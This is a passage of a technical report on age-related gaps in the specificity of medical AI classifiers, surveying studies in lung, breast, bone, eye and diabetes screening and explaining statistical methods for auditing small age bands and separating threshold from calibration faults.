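At the first threshold, specificity was lower in the older half by 7 points for Venkadesh21 (calculated before rounding) and by 12 points for the other two models. The two neural networks found about 90% of the cancers in both halves, so the older participants had more false alarms without better detection.

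At the stricter second threshold, the gaps shrank to between 3 and 5 points. A strict threshold lies well above most healthy people's scores in both age groups, so a shift in scores pushes fewer of them across it. An evaluator who looks only at a strict threshold could conclude that a model performs similarly in both age groups, while a clinic using a lenient one would see a substantial gap. At the 6% threshold, PanCan2b's scores would lead to an early repeat scan for 31% of the cancer-free scans from people over 61, compared with 21% of those from younger people.

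Differences in ranking were small, and only PanCan2b's came close to statistical significance. Gaur and colleagues looked for other risk factors that might explain the gaps between the sexes and between racial groups, but did not do this for age, because age is itself an established risk factor for cancer. Their participants' ages spanned only 20 years, so differences could be larger in a screening programme with a wider age range.

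### Breast screening

*Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (Radiological Society of North America, 2024) summarises a Duke University study that found evidence of the same pattern in mammography. Researchers ran a commercial, FDA-approved algorithm on the mammograms of 4,855 women, none of whom was diagnosed with breast cancer in the next two years, so every flag was a false alarm. False alarms were significantly more likely in women aged 71 to 80, and less likely in women aged 41 to 50, than in women aged 51 to 60. The summary gives no rates, so it shows the direction of the difference but not its size. The study also cannot show the cause, because without any cancers it could not measure sensitivity or AUROC.

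Calcium deposits in the breast arteries of a 59-year-old woman caused one of the illustrated false alarms. These deposits are not cancer and become more common with age, so they are a plausible example of how healthy older people can resemble people with cancer.

A larger study, *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025), tested software from the South Korean company Lunit that reads tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The study used 163,449 screening exams from one US hospital network and the software's commercial threshold, a score of 0.10.

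| Age | Exams with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 182 of 38,045 (0.5%) | 71% | 95% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 50 to 74 | 998 of 110,626 (0.9%) | 72% | 93% | 8% | 0.91 |
| 75 and over | 188 of 14,673 (1.3%) | 81% | 88% | 8% | 0.91 |

The paper describes performance as robust across age, race and ethnicity. The published version (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and Lee, *Nature Communications*, 2026) covers 167,860 exams and also reports robust performance across demographic groups. Lunit helped fund the work, and the 2025 version has three Lunit employees as authors.

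The description is fair for AUROC, which barely changes with age, but not for the false positive rate, which rises from 5% in the youngest group to 12% in the oldest. The confidence intervals are about one point wide or less, so chance cannot explain the rise. The rise doesn't show in the overall specificity of 93% because only 9% of the exams come from women aged 75 or over.

The difference in prevalence is large enough to account for the gap. Cancer was 2.7 times as common in the oldest group's exams as in the youngest group's. For a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.91, the log-odds formulas predict that this difference alone would raise a 5% false positive rate to about 13% and a 71% sensitivity to about 86%. The observed figures were 12% and 81%. Other causes could produce similar numbers, but the oldest women's results could occur without the model performing poorly on their images.

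Two newer studies instead compare the software's performance with a radiologist's within each age group. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found that the software's specificity was no more than five points below the first human reader's in any subgroup. Its specificity was significantly higher than the reader's among women aged 50 to 54, and its advantage in sensitivity was greatest among women over 65. The software's scores may rise with age faster than a radiologist's suspicion does, which would explain this pattern, though other explanations are possible.

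*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) covers 45,602 women and reports no notable difference, at any age, between readings with the software as second reader and readings by humans alone. Its comparisons of sensitivity are imprecise because 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. Specificity with the software could still fall with age if the human readers' specificity falls too. The study does suggest that such software would not leave older women much worse off than current practice does.

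### Bone density

The smallest gap comes from a tool whose cut-off already depends on age. In *Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested software that estimates bone density from an ordinary chest X-ray. They compared it with DXA, the standard bone scan, in 2,384 adults who had paid for a health check in Taiwan.

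From age 50, the software flags people whose estimated bone density is far below that of a healthy young adult (a T-score of −2.5 or lower). Under 50, it flags people whose density is low for their age (a Z-score of −2.0 or lower). The definition of disease changes in the same way, so comparing the two age groups does not test a common threshold.

Chen and colleagues report results for 12 groups defined by age, sex and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). Combining these groups by age gives a specificity of 94% under 50 (1,567 of 1,669 people) and 91% at 50 and over (512 of 564). Prevalence was about 1% in the younger group and 13% in the older group. The 3-point gap in specificity is small for such a large difference in prevalence, for two likely reasons. The software ranked people very well, with an AUROC of at least 0.93 in every group, and the milder cut-off for younger people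 probably flags more of them than a single cut-off of −2.5 would.

The gap between age groups is larger among women than the combined figures show. Among women with a normal BMI, specificity was 94% for those under 50 and 85% for those aged 50 or over, while prevalence rose from under 1% to 22%. Among men with a normal BMI, specificity was slightly higher in the older group, at 91% compared with 88%. Some of the 12 groups are too small to interpret, such as underweight men aged 50 or over, a group of five people.

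### Eye disease

Some of the largest relative differences come from OphMAE, a foundation model for retinal scans. Foundation models learn general features from a large collection of data, in this case unlabelled images, and are then adapted to particular tasks. In *OphMAE*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model on 17 diagnostic tasks using 48,340 pairs of scans from 8,191 patients, reserving about half of the patients for testing.

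In several tasks, the false positive rate was more than 1.5 times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for patients aged 45 to 64. It was more than four times as high for glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration (which damages central vision) and posterior vitreous detachment (in which the gel inside the eye pulls away from the retina).

A ratio alone does not show how many people are affected. A fourfold ratio could mean that false alarms rise from 2% of healthy middle-aged patients to 8% of healthy patients in the oldest group, which is a modest gap, or from 20% to 80%, which is a very large one. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the middle-aged group's false positive rate in these three tasks cannot exceed 25%, but both examples fit within that limit.

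Sensitivity was also higher at 75 and over in several tasks, including detecting blocked retinal vessels and drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. AUROC was usually lower. The older patients' scores were therefore probably higher overall, and the model was also worse at ranking older patients with disease above those without it, as in many of Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray models. Chang and colleagues suggest that the gap exists partly because these diseases are strongly linked to age, and that other age-related changes in the eye make older patients' scans harder to interpret.

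The false positive rates may be lower than they would be in a clinic, because the healthy comparison group consisted of patients with no recorded retinal disease or glaucoma. Many older patients in an eye clinic have an eye disease other than the one being tested for, and they may be more likely to get false positives.

### Which gaps amount to a collapse

None of the studies in this section reports a clear specificity collapse. The clearest example in a deployed classifier is still the North West London blood-pressure model. The gaps between age groups in the skin and retinal models are wide enough that specificity may have collapsed in one age band for some of them, but the published gaps do not establish this. PanCan2b's specificity was low in both older (39%) and younger (51%) participants, mainly because its threshold was lenient for everyone.

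The breast tomosynthesis and lung results show moderate gaps, which matter to the people who have the extra scans and biopsies but are much smaller than the gap in the running example. Low prevalence helps to explain why they are smaller. Cancer was present in about 1% of the oldest women's breast exams, whereas half of the older patients in the running example have the condition.

The table lists the main results, along with two studies from earlier in the report for comparison. Arrows run from younger to older groups.

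| Study | Patients or images | Threshold | Difference by age | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ihenetu and colleagues, high blood pressure | NHS records, North West London | One for all ages | Specificity at most about 10% at ages 70 to 79 | Collapse |
| Lotfinia and colleagues, glaucoma | 3,000 test images, 8 models | 80% sensitivity in validation | Median gap in false positive rate of 42 points | Large, possible collapse |
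| Lotfinia and colleagues, skin cancer | 7,636 test images, 8 models | 80% sensitivity in validation | Median gap in false positive rate of 32 points | Large, possible collapse |
| Nashnoush and colleagues, obstructed airways | Chest X-rays | One for all ages | Specificity 92% → 60% | Large |
| Gaur and colleagues, lung cancer | 5,911 CT scans, 3 models | 90% overall sensitivity | Specificity 70% → 64%, 57% → 45% and 51% → 39% | Moderate |
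| Brown-Mulry and colleagues, breast cancer | 163,449 exams | Commercial score of 0.10 | Specificity 95% → 93% → 88% | Moderate |
| Chen and colleagues, low bone density | 2,384 adults | Changes at age 50 | Specificity 94% → 91% | Small |
| Chang and colleagues, eye disease | 8,191 patients, 17 tasks | Not stated | False positive rate over 4 times as high in 3 tasks | Unclear, ratios only |
| RSNA, breast cancer | 4,855 negative exams | Not stated | More false alarms at ages 71 to 80 | Unclear, no rates |

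## Measuring specificity in a small age group

To confirm that specificity collapses in one age band, an evaluator has to measure it there, but the band may contain few people without the condition. The order of the steps matters because choices made after seeing the results can create or remove a gap between age bands.

1. Choose the age bands before looking at any results.
2. Fix the decision threshold, using data other than the test set.
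3. Count the people with and without the condition in each band.
4. Report sensitivity, specificity and the share flagged in each band, each with an interval.
5. Compare the bands, allowing for the gap that chance alone would produce.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.

In their paper on *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing patient groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. If an evaluator calculates specificity for every five-year age span, finds the lowest figure at ages 78 to 82 and tests only that span, the test does not account for the other spans examined, so a chance dip can look like a real difference.

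The evaluator should keep the threshold fixed even when resampling the test patients to measure uncertainty, as Lotfinia and colleagues did.

The share of patients flagged in each age band belongs in the report because it uses every patient in the band, including those whose true status is unknown. The North West London model flagged 96% of people in their seventies, and a share that high needs a closer look whatever the band's specificity appears to be.

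### Precision depends on the number of healthy people

Suppose a test set contains 80 older patients, half of them healthy, and the classifier correctly labels 10 of the 40 healthy patients as healthy. Its specificity in this group is 25%, but another 40 healthy people from the same population would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the sampling were repeated many times and an interval computed each time, about 95% of the intervals would include the true specificity.

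The Wilson interval suits small groups. It includes every true specificity P that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed figure, where the standard error is √(P(1 − P)/n) and n is the number of healthy people. With 40 healthy people and an observed specificity of 25%, the interval runs from 14% to 40%. If the true specificity were 40%, the standard error would be 7.7 points, and the observed 25% would lie just within 1.96 standard errors.

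That range is wide, but all of it is far below the 77% specificity of the younger patients in the running example. A sample of 40 healthy people can therefore be enough to detect a severe gap in specificity, but it is too small to measure the gap precisely or rule out a moderate one. If the classifier had cleared 30 of the 40, the interval would run from 60% to 86%.

The total number of patients in an age band is a poor guide to how precisely specificity can be estimated. For each number of healthy people, the table shows the interval around an observed specificity of 25% and how many patients the band must contain to include that many healthy people.

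| Healthy people | Cleared | 95% Wilson interval | Band size at 10% prevalence | Band size at 50% prevalence | Band size at 90% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 11% to 47% | 22 | 40 | 200 |
| 40 | 10 | 14% to 40% | 44 | 80 | 400 |
| 100 | 25 | 18% to 34% | 111 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 292 | 73 | 20% to 30% | 324 | 584 | 2,920 |

Many evaluators use the simpler Wald interval, which calculates the standard error from the observed specificity instead of from each possible true specificity. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* that it is unreliable in small samples and when the proportion is close to 0 or 1. If a classifier wrongly flags all eight healthy people in a sample, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 32%. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) point out in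 *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that a zero-width interval hides the uncertainty. They tested several interval methods on 24 imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval could need from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending partly on the performance measure.

### How many healthy people an evaluation needs

Whittle and colleagues turn the calculation around to find the number of people needed for a chosen precision:

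healthy people needed = specificity × (1 − specificity) / (standard error)²

The suggested 95% confidence interval for specificity is no more than 10 points wide, which requires a standard error of about 2.55 points or less. For a specificity near 75%, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.0255², or about 290 healthy people. A specificity of 25% requires the same number, and 50% requires the most, about 385, so an evaluator who doesn't know what to expect should plan for 50%. Dividing the number of healthy people by one minus the prevalence in the age group gives the total number of patients needed.

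In the running example, one patient in 20 is both older and healthy, so an evaluator who takes patients as they come would need about 5,800 of them to find 290 healthy older people. Recruiting extra healthy older people is cheaper, and it does not distort specificity if the evaluator draws them at random from the healthy older people on whom the clinic would use the tool. But the extra recruitment distorts the share flagged and the positive predictive value, so the evaluator must recalculate both using the true prevalence.

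An evaluation that is large enough to measure sensitivity can be far too small to measure specificity. Whittle and colleagues calculated the sample size needed to evaluate a model that predicts which adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. At a 10% threshold, they expected a sensitivity of about 99% and a specificity of about 15%. A confidence interval 10 percentage points wide required 42 patients for sensitivity and 338 for specificity. At a 30% threshold, specificity required 675 patients. A free program, pmvalsampsize, does these calculations.

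A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, criticise such rules because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting. With 100 healthy people, an observed specificity of 75% would have an interval of 66% to 82%. Assessing calibration usually takes even more data. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, using a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. For an existing dataset, they recommend calculating the expected precision before starting the evaluation, which would show early on if the oldest band can't support a conclusion.

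Another approach is to decide the lowest acceptable value in advance and make the study large enough to show that the tool exceeds it. *Targeted test evaluation* illustrates this with rules for diagnosing a bacterial throat infection. With a minimum sensitivity of 85% and an expected sensitivity of 92%, the study needs 179 infected people. Similarly, if a clinic requires a specificity of at least 50% in its oldest patients and expects 60%, it needs about 210 healthy patients from that group to have a 90% chance of showing that specificity exceeds 50%.

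### The gap that chance produces

Suppose true specificity is 75% in each of four age bands, and the test set has 100 healthy people per band. The measured specificities will still differ by chance, and the highest will be about 9 points above the lowest on average. With 40 healthy people per band, the average gap is about 14 points, and with ten bands of 40 it is about 21. Because the gap between the best and worst band can't be negative, chance differences make it positive on average, and dividing patients more finely makes it larger.

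Lotfinia and colleagues estimated this chance gap for their 133 models by resampling the test set. They drew each resample at random with replacement, with as many patients as the full test set. For each resample, they calculated every group's false positive rate and subtracted that group's rate in the full test set, which removes the real differences between the groups and leaves only the sampling noise. The largest remaining value minus the smallest is one chance gap, and the average over all the resamples is the expected gap. The p-value is roughly the share of resamples whose chance gap is at least as large as the observed gap.

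One of their models, for detecting a collapsed lung, flagged 34% of X-rays from Asian patients without the condition and 11% of those from Hispanic or Latino patients. The gap was 23 points, compared with about 2.6 expected by chance. For each test, they also report roughly how large a gap must be to count as significant before correction, so readers can judge how informative a non-significant result is.

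A recent breast cancer model shows why the expected gap matters. Khatibi (2026), in *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning*, tested whether the model could predict which patients would die within five years, and reported false positive rates by age at a 20% threshold. Here the "healthy" people are those who survived five years. The paper gives no intervals for these rates, but the counts behind them follow from the published figures:

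| Age | Patients | Survived five years | False alarms | False positive rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 63 | 52 | 4 | 7.7% | 3% to 18% |
| 50 to 60 | 83 | 70 | 9 | 12.9% | 7% to 23% |
| 60 to 70 | 117 | 94 | 7 | 7.4% | 4% to 15% |
| 70 and over | 94 | 65 | 6 | 9.2% | 4% to 19% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 5.4 points. If the true rate were the same at every age, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points in bands of these sizes. The data are consistent with Khatibi's conclusion that the model has no major age-related bias, but also with a false positive rate two or three times as high in one band as in another.

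### Comparing bands and correcting for the number of comparisons

A test of the best-to-worst gap can show that the bands differ, but not which band is responsible. To find out, an evaluator can compare each band with all the patients outside it, as Sutariya and Petersen do and as Bissoto and colleagues do. With five bands this takes five tests, while comparing every pair takes ten. The evaluator should test the difference itself, because two bands can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. If a classifier correctly classifies 60 of 100 healthy people in one band and 75 of 100 in another, the intervals overlap (50% to 69% and 66% to 82%), but the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02).

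Each extra test adds another chance of a false finding. Five independent tests at the usual 0.05 level have a 23% chance of producing at least one when no band truly differs. Suppose the five p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. Three common corrections give different results:

- Bonferroni, which Bissoto and colleagues use, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Only 0.004 is below the resulting limit of 0.01.
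- Holm–Bonferroni, which Sutariya and Petersen use, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first two count as significant.
- Benjamini–Hochberg, which Lotfinia and colleagues use, limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It accepts the first three.

Holm–Bonferroni is a sensible default for a handful of age bands, because it gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and detects every difference that Bonferroni would. Benjamini–Hochberg makes more sense for a survey of many models, where a few false findings matter less. An evaluator who already suspects the oldest band can name that comparison in advance as the main one and test it without correction.

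### Counting patients, not images

The intervals above assume that each healthy person contributes one independent observation. But many test sets contain several images or hospital stays per patient, and if a healthy patient's chest has features that the model classifies as abnormal, every image of that patient may produce a false positive.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured the effect of treating images from the same patient as independent. They shuffled the recorded race among patients 100 times, so that the "race groups" differed only by chance, and then tested two image networks on 13 findings. A sound test should then give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. For false positive rates, this happened in 5% of tests when they resampled patients with all their images, and in 52% when they treated images as independent. The problem was smaller for sensitivity (21%) and AUROC (13%),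 probably because most images lack any given finding, so one patient can supply many similar images without it.

Across the real comparisons, the gap in false positive rate expected by chance was typically 2.1 times as large when estimated by resampling patients as when estimated by treating images as independent. This means 100 images carried about as much information as 23 independent ones, so a Wilson interval calculated from the number of images would be much too narrow.

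An evaluator can resample whole patients or keep one record per patient. Sutariya and Petersen kept one chest X-ray per patient, choosing an image with the most disease labels to reduce labelling errors. A random choice would be better for measuring specificity, because their rule tends to discard healthy images.

### Choices that hide or create a collapse

A single specificity figure for a wide age band can hide a much lower value in a small part of it. Suppose a group of 1,000 people aged 65 and over has 600 people aged 65 to 74, 300 aged 75 to 84 and 100 aged 85 or over, with prevalence of 20%, 30% and 50% respectively. With the classifier and 10% threshold from the running example, specificity in the three bands is 58%, 44% and 24%. Specificity for the whole group is 52%, and the oldest band has little effect on it because only 50 of the 740 healthy people are 85 or over.

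In a narrow age band, one or two people can make specificity appear to collapse. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models for choosing which patients should be offered a conversation about end-of-life care. Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so they asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. Patients counted as positive if the clinician would not have been surprised.

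On the general hospital wards, prevalence rose from 12% at ages 20 to 30 to 94% at ages 90 to 100. The oldest group had 18 patients, and only one counted as not having the condition. A commercial model from the health records company Epic flagged that patient, so its specificity was 0%, with a published interval of 0% to 0%. In primary care, three patients aged 90 to 100 counted as not having the condition. The model flagged two of them, so its specificity was 33%, with an interval of −33% to 67%.

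These impossible intervals came from the bootstrap, which resamples the patients. Resampling one person always returns the same person, and the version Lu and colleagues used can give limits below 0% or above 100%. The Wilson intervals would be 0% to 79% and 6% to 79%. Lu and colleagues sensibly called any result based on fewer than ten patients inconclusive. Their calculation that 66 hospital patients would be enough applied to one overall measure of calibration, not to any age band.

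Their ten-year age bands may also have obscured a real gap in specificity between older and younger patients. On the same wards, a model Stanford had developed itself correctly classified as negative 12 of 21 healthy patients aged 70 to 80, 3 of 6 aged 80 to 90 and the only one aged 90 to 100. Lu and colleagues reported the low specificity at ages 70 to 80 and treated the older bands as inconclusive. Specificity was 57% (16 of 28) across the three bands combined, compared with 95% (93 of 98) for younger patients.

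Nobody chose that combined band in advance, and some patients appear in the data more than once, so the gap needs testing on new data. Merging bands is legitimate when evaluators set the rule before seeing specificity and base it only on the counts, for example by joining neighbouring bands until each has 100 healthy people. If they merge bands after seeing specificity, they can hide a band with low specificity by combining it with a better one.

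Dropping small age bands from a report hides the classifier's performance on them. The age bands in Khatibi's tables contain 357 of the 380 test patients. The other 23 are presumably under 40, and Khatibi reports applying a minimum group size. The published totals imply that about 17 of the 23 survived five years. That is too few for a precise estimate of specificity but enough to reveal a severe problem. If the classifier cleared only 4 of the 17, the interval for specificity would be 10% to 47%. A report should list such a band with its counts and interval, even if it draws no conclusion.

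A minimum should also apply to the number of healthy people in each group. Lotfinia and colleagues required at least 20 labelled images per group, including at least one with the finding and one without, so a group of 19 images with the finding and one without would have qualified. Their age bands were much larger than this minimum.

*Missing healthy controls* can bias the specificity estimate in either direction. The estimate will be too high if the comparison group consists of unusually healthy volunteers, and too low if doctors mostly give the confirmatory test to people the classifier has flagged. Suppose every flagged older patient in the running example has the test, but only a fifth of the unflagged older patients do. The evaluator then knows of 381 healthy people who were flagged and about 24 who were not, so specificity appears to be 6% instead of the true 24%.

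### What audit tools do with small groups

Several recent tools automate comparisons between patient groups, but they measure different things. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives each test a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, based on bootstrap intervals. The inconclusive verdict is useful because a very wide interval can otherwise look like a pass. But its check of patient groups compares AUROC and calibration. In the running example, the older patients have the same AUROC as the younger ones and their scores are calibrated, so a classifier with 24% specificity in the older group could pass.

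Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compare error rates between age groups directly, taking the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false positive rate. They also calculate the smallest gap that a statistical test could reliably detect. In their simulated data on 16 diseases, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. The smallest detectable gap was 33 points. They conclude that they could not distinguish the absence of a disparity from a lack of data, and that auditors should report this limitation when it arises.

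Their formula for the smallest detectable gap is about 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is 0.30 and n is the number of people with the condition in the smallest group. That n is right for sensitivity, but for specificity it should be the number of people without the condition. The oldest hospital band in Lu and colleagues' audit had 17 patients with the condition, which gives a detectable gap of 44 percentage points. It had one patient without the condition, which gives 181 points. A gap cannot exceed 100 points, so no gap in specificity was detectable.

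The meval toolbox comes closest to the procedure described here. It reports specificity with Wilson intervals and compares each group with the rest of the data by shuffling the group labels many times and checking how often the shuffled gap, relative to its standard error, is at least as large as the real one. It leaves out groups below a minimum size that the user sets.

| Tool | Group comparison | Treatment of uncertain or small groups | Main weakness for detecting a specificity collapse |
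|---|---|---|---|
| RISED | AUROC and calibration | Can return "inconclusive" | A collapse can pass if ranking and calibration are equal |
| KAISEN | Sensitivity and false positive rate | Flags groups below a minimum size and reports the smallest detectable gap | Calculates that gap from ill people |
| meval | Includes sensitivity, specificity and AUROC | Omits groups below a minimum size chosen by the user | Small groups can disappear from the results |

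KAISEN and meval both apply their minimum to the whole group, so an evaluator using either should also report the number of healthy people in each age band and list every band that the software left out or did not test.

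## Finding out whether the threshold or the model is at fault

Once an evaluator confirms low specificity in one age band, the remedy depends on whether the threshold, the scores or the model's ranking is at fault. The four checks below distinguish these cases. Their order matters because a band that fails an early check can still pass a later one.

### Compare AUROC across the bands

If AUROC is similar across age bands, the bands are at different points on similar ROC curves, and changing the threshold can move them. In the running example, older and younger patients both have an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold of 50%, the older patients' sensitivity and specificity would both be 77%, the same as the younger patients' at 10%. But the model would then miss 113 of the 500 ill older people instead of 7, so matching the younger patients' results may not justify the change.

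Bissoto and colleagues examined 15 clusters of chest X-rays. Specificity differed significantly from that of the remaining images in 10 clusters, but AUROC differed significantly in only one. In that cluster, AUROC differed by 0.19 and the model's predictions were heavily skewed towards positive, so low specificity can also occur alongside poor ranking.

If AUROC is clearly lower in one age group than in the others, no threshold restores both error rates there. Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, trained a model on 15,685 people from a US health survey to estimate who has diabetes from eight predictors that need no blood test, such as age, BMI and smoking. When they tested it on 1,285,783 people from a telephone survey, AUROC was 0.74 at ages 18 to 39, 0.73 at 40 to 59 and 0.61 at 60 and over.

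Those AUROCs limit what any threshold can achieve. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that detects 90% of people with diabetes would correctly classify about 36% of people without it in the youngest band, but only 18% in the oldest. A threshold that makes sensitivity and specificity equal would give about 68% for both in the youngest band and 58% in the oldest. Pall and colleagues do not report specificity by age, so the actual gap in false alarms is unknown. They suggest recalibrating the scores for vulnerable groups, but that would not raise the oldest band's AUROC of 0.61, because recalibration keeps patients in the same order.

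A lower AUROC does not prove that the developers built the model badly, because AUROC also depends on how varied the patients are. People with similar risks are hard to rank. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a study of a heart disease model in which AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. Diabetes risk scores may lose accuracy in old age for a related reason. *Validation of the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) in a Central‐European Population*, a Hungarian study, found that the score ranked people aged 65 and over less well, and suggests that the very old are a selected group of healthy survivors.

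An evaluator should compare an age band's AUROC with those of other bands, never with the pooled AUROC, which also reflects how easily the model ranks old people above young ones. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* reports a Chilean model for high blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.89 overall but between 0.74 and 0.76 in each of three age bands. Comparing only the oldest band with the overall figure would wrongly suggest that the model fails older people in particular.

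Comparing AUROC between age bands may not show whether the model is at fault. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87 across age bands as the share of patients with the outcome rose from 27% to 60%. A change in the mix of patients could explain the drop, but these figures don't establish that it did. Similar AUROCs can also mislead. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a statistical test, based on the change in AUROC, that found no difference between two populations because the effects of weaker predictors and more varied patients in the second population cancelled out.

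To tell whether an age group is hard to classify or the model fits it badly, one can train a new model on that group's patients alone, with the same inputs, and test it on other patients of that age. If the new model ranks them better than the original does, the original was at fault. If it does no better, and the group supplied enough training data, the inputs probably contain too little information at that age.

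### Check calibration within the band

Two numbers summarise calibration in a band. The evaluator fits a line to the band's patients:

log-odds of having the condition = intercept + slope × log-odds of the score

With perfect calibration, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Evaluators usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, in which case a negative intercept means the scores are too high overall and a positive one means they are too low. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. To test whether two bands differ in slope, the evaluator should first give each band its own intercept, as *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) does for groups of heart transplant patients. Otherwise a difference in intercept can look like a difference in slope.

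Recalibration replaces each score with the value the line gives. The table shows the effect on specificity in five versions of the running example's older band, all with a 10% threshold and an AUROC of 0.86.

| Older band | Intercept | Slope | Specificity before | Specificity after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, prevalence 50% | 0 | 1 | 24% | 24% |
| Prevalence 50%, but half the healthy older people were missing from the training data | −0.69 | 1 | 12% | 24% |
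| Prevalence 10%, but everyone's findings look one standard deviation worse than they should | −1.5 | 1 | 40% | 77% |
| Prevalence 50%, scores too flat (log-odds half the correct size) | 0 | 2 | 1% | 24% |
| Prevalence 50%, scores too extreme (log-odds twice the correct size) | 0 | 0.5 | 51% | 24% |

Recalibration changes nothing in the first row because the scores are already right, so only a different threshold would move the operating point. In the second row, recalibration removes the part of the problem caused by the missing patients, and in the third it removes all of it. The last two rows have perfect intercepts, so an evaluator who checked only the intercept would miss these cases.

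Recalibrating the scores for one age band flags the same patients as keeping the old scores and giving that band its own threshold. In the second row, it is equivalent to raising the older patients' threshold from 10% to 18%. But recalibration corrects an error, while changing the threshold on calibrated scores is a new decision about how much harm to accept.

Recalibration can also reduce specificity, as the last row shows. It would probably do so for the models in *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)*, which use repeated blood tests to look for bowel cancer in general practice. The models were well calibrated under 50 but increasingly underestimated risk at older ages, most of all at 80 to 89. Recalibration would therefore raise older people's scores and flag more of them. AUROC also generally fell with age, ranging from 0.54 to 0.63, so the models also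 rank patients poorly, which recalibration cannot fix.

If the model predicts a future event, treatment can make its scores look miscalibrated even when they aren't. Suppose doctors treat the highest-risk older patients and prevent some of the events. Fewer events then occur than predicted, so scores that were right for untreated patients look too high. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) handles this by estimating what would have happened without treatment and comparing the scores with that estimate.

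An evaluator can also measure how much of a performance gap between two groups comes from calibration. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recalibrates the model within each group and measures the gap again. Any gap that remains reflects a difference in how well the scores separate patients with the outcome from those without it. In its intensive care example, the scores separated these patients better among African Americans but were worse calibrated for them, and the calibration effect was larger.

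### Check where the test set's prevalence comes from

An age band can have a high prevalence and look calibrated only because of how researchers collected the data. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* used EMBED, a mammogram collection from Emory University, where the prevalence among women under 40 was 28%. That figure probably came from oversampling high-risk patients, and it counts every image that a radiologist rated suspicious or worse as positive. In the study's other collection, where positive means cancer, the prevalence among women under 40 was 1% (5 of 476 images).

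Oversampling positive cases would not by itself distort specificity, but it would distort positive predictive value and calibration. The published figures for women under 40 imply a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of 99.5%. With 28% of images positive, 98% of those flagged are truly positive. With 1% positive, only 59% would be. If the researchers instead chose women by symptoms or family history, the healthy women in the sample may also be unusual, and the specificity may not apply elsewhere.

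An evaluator may wrongly accept a collapsed band as unavoidable. Suppose the older patients in the running example came from a specialist clinic, but the classifier will serve general practices where only 20% of older patients have the condition. The band is calibrated on the test set, where prevalence is 50%, so recalibration seems pointless. In general practice, however, the odds implied by every score would be four times too high, which corresponds to a recalibration intercept of −1.39. If ill patients are otherwise similar in both settings, and healthy patients are too, recalibrating for general practice would raise specificity there from 24% to 58%. The evaluator should therefore compare each band's prevalence with that of consecutive patients in the intended setting, and find out how the researchers recruited people with and without the condition.

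### Compare like with like

Two age bands differ in many ways at once, and a weighted comparison shows which difference accounts for a gap in specificity. Pfohl and colleagues weight each patient in the whole test population by how likely someone with the same value of a given characteristic is to belong to the band, so that the weighted population has the same mix of that characteristic as the band. The evaluator then subtracts the weighted population's specificity from the band's own. If the difference is close to zero, the characteristic accounts for the gap.

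In the running example, about 3% of patients who score 5% are in the older band, compared with about 45% of those who score 60%. Matching on the score therefore gives a patient who scores 60% about 15 times the weight of one who scores 5%. The weighted population has a specificity of 24%, the same as in the older band. The evaluator could also match on the patients' findings (the covariates) or on whether they have the condition (the outcome).

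| Match on | What the comparison tests | Older band in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Whether patients with the same findings get the same results at every age | Gap remains, because the model also uses age |
| Outcome | Whether a difference in prevalence accounts for the gap | Gap stays at 50 points (24% against 74%) |
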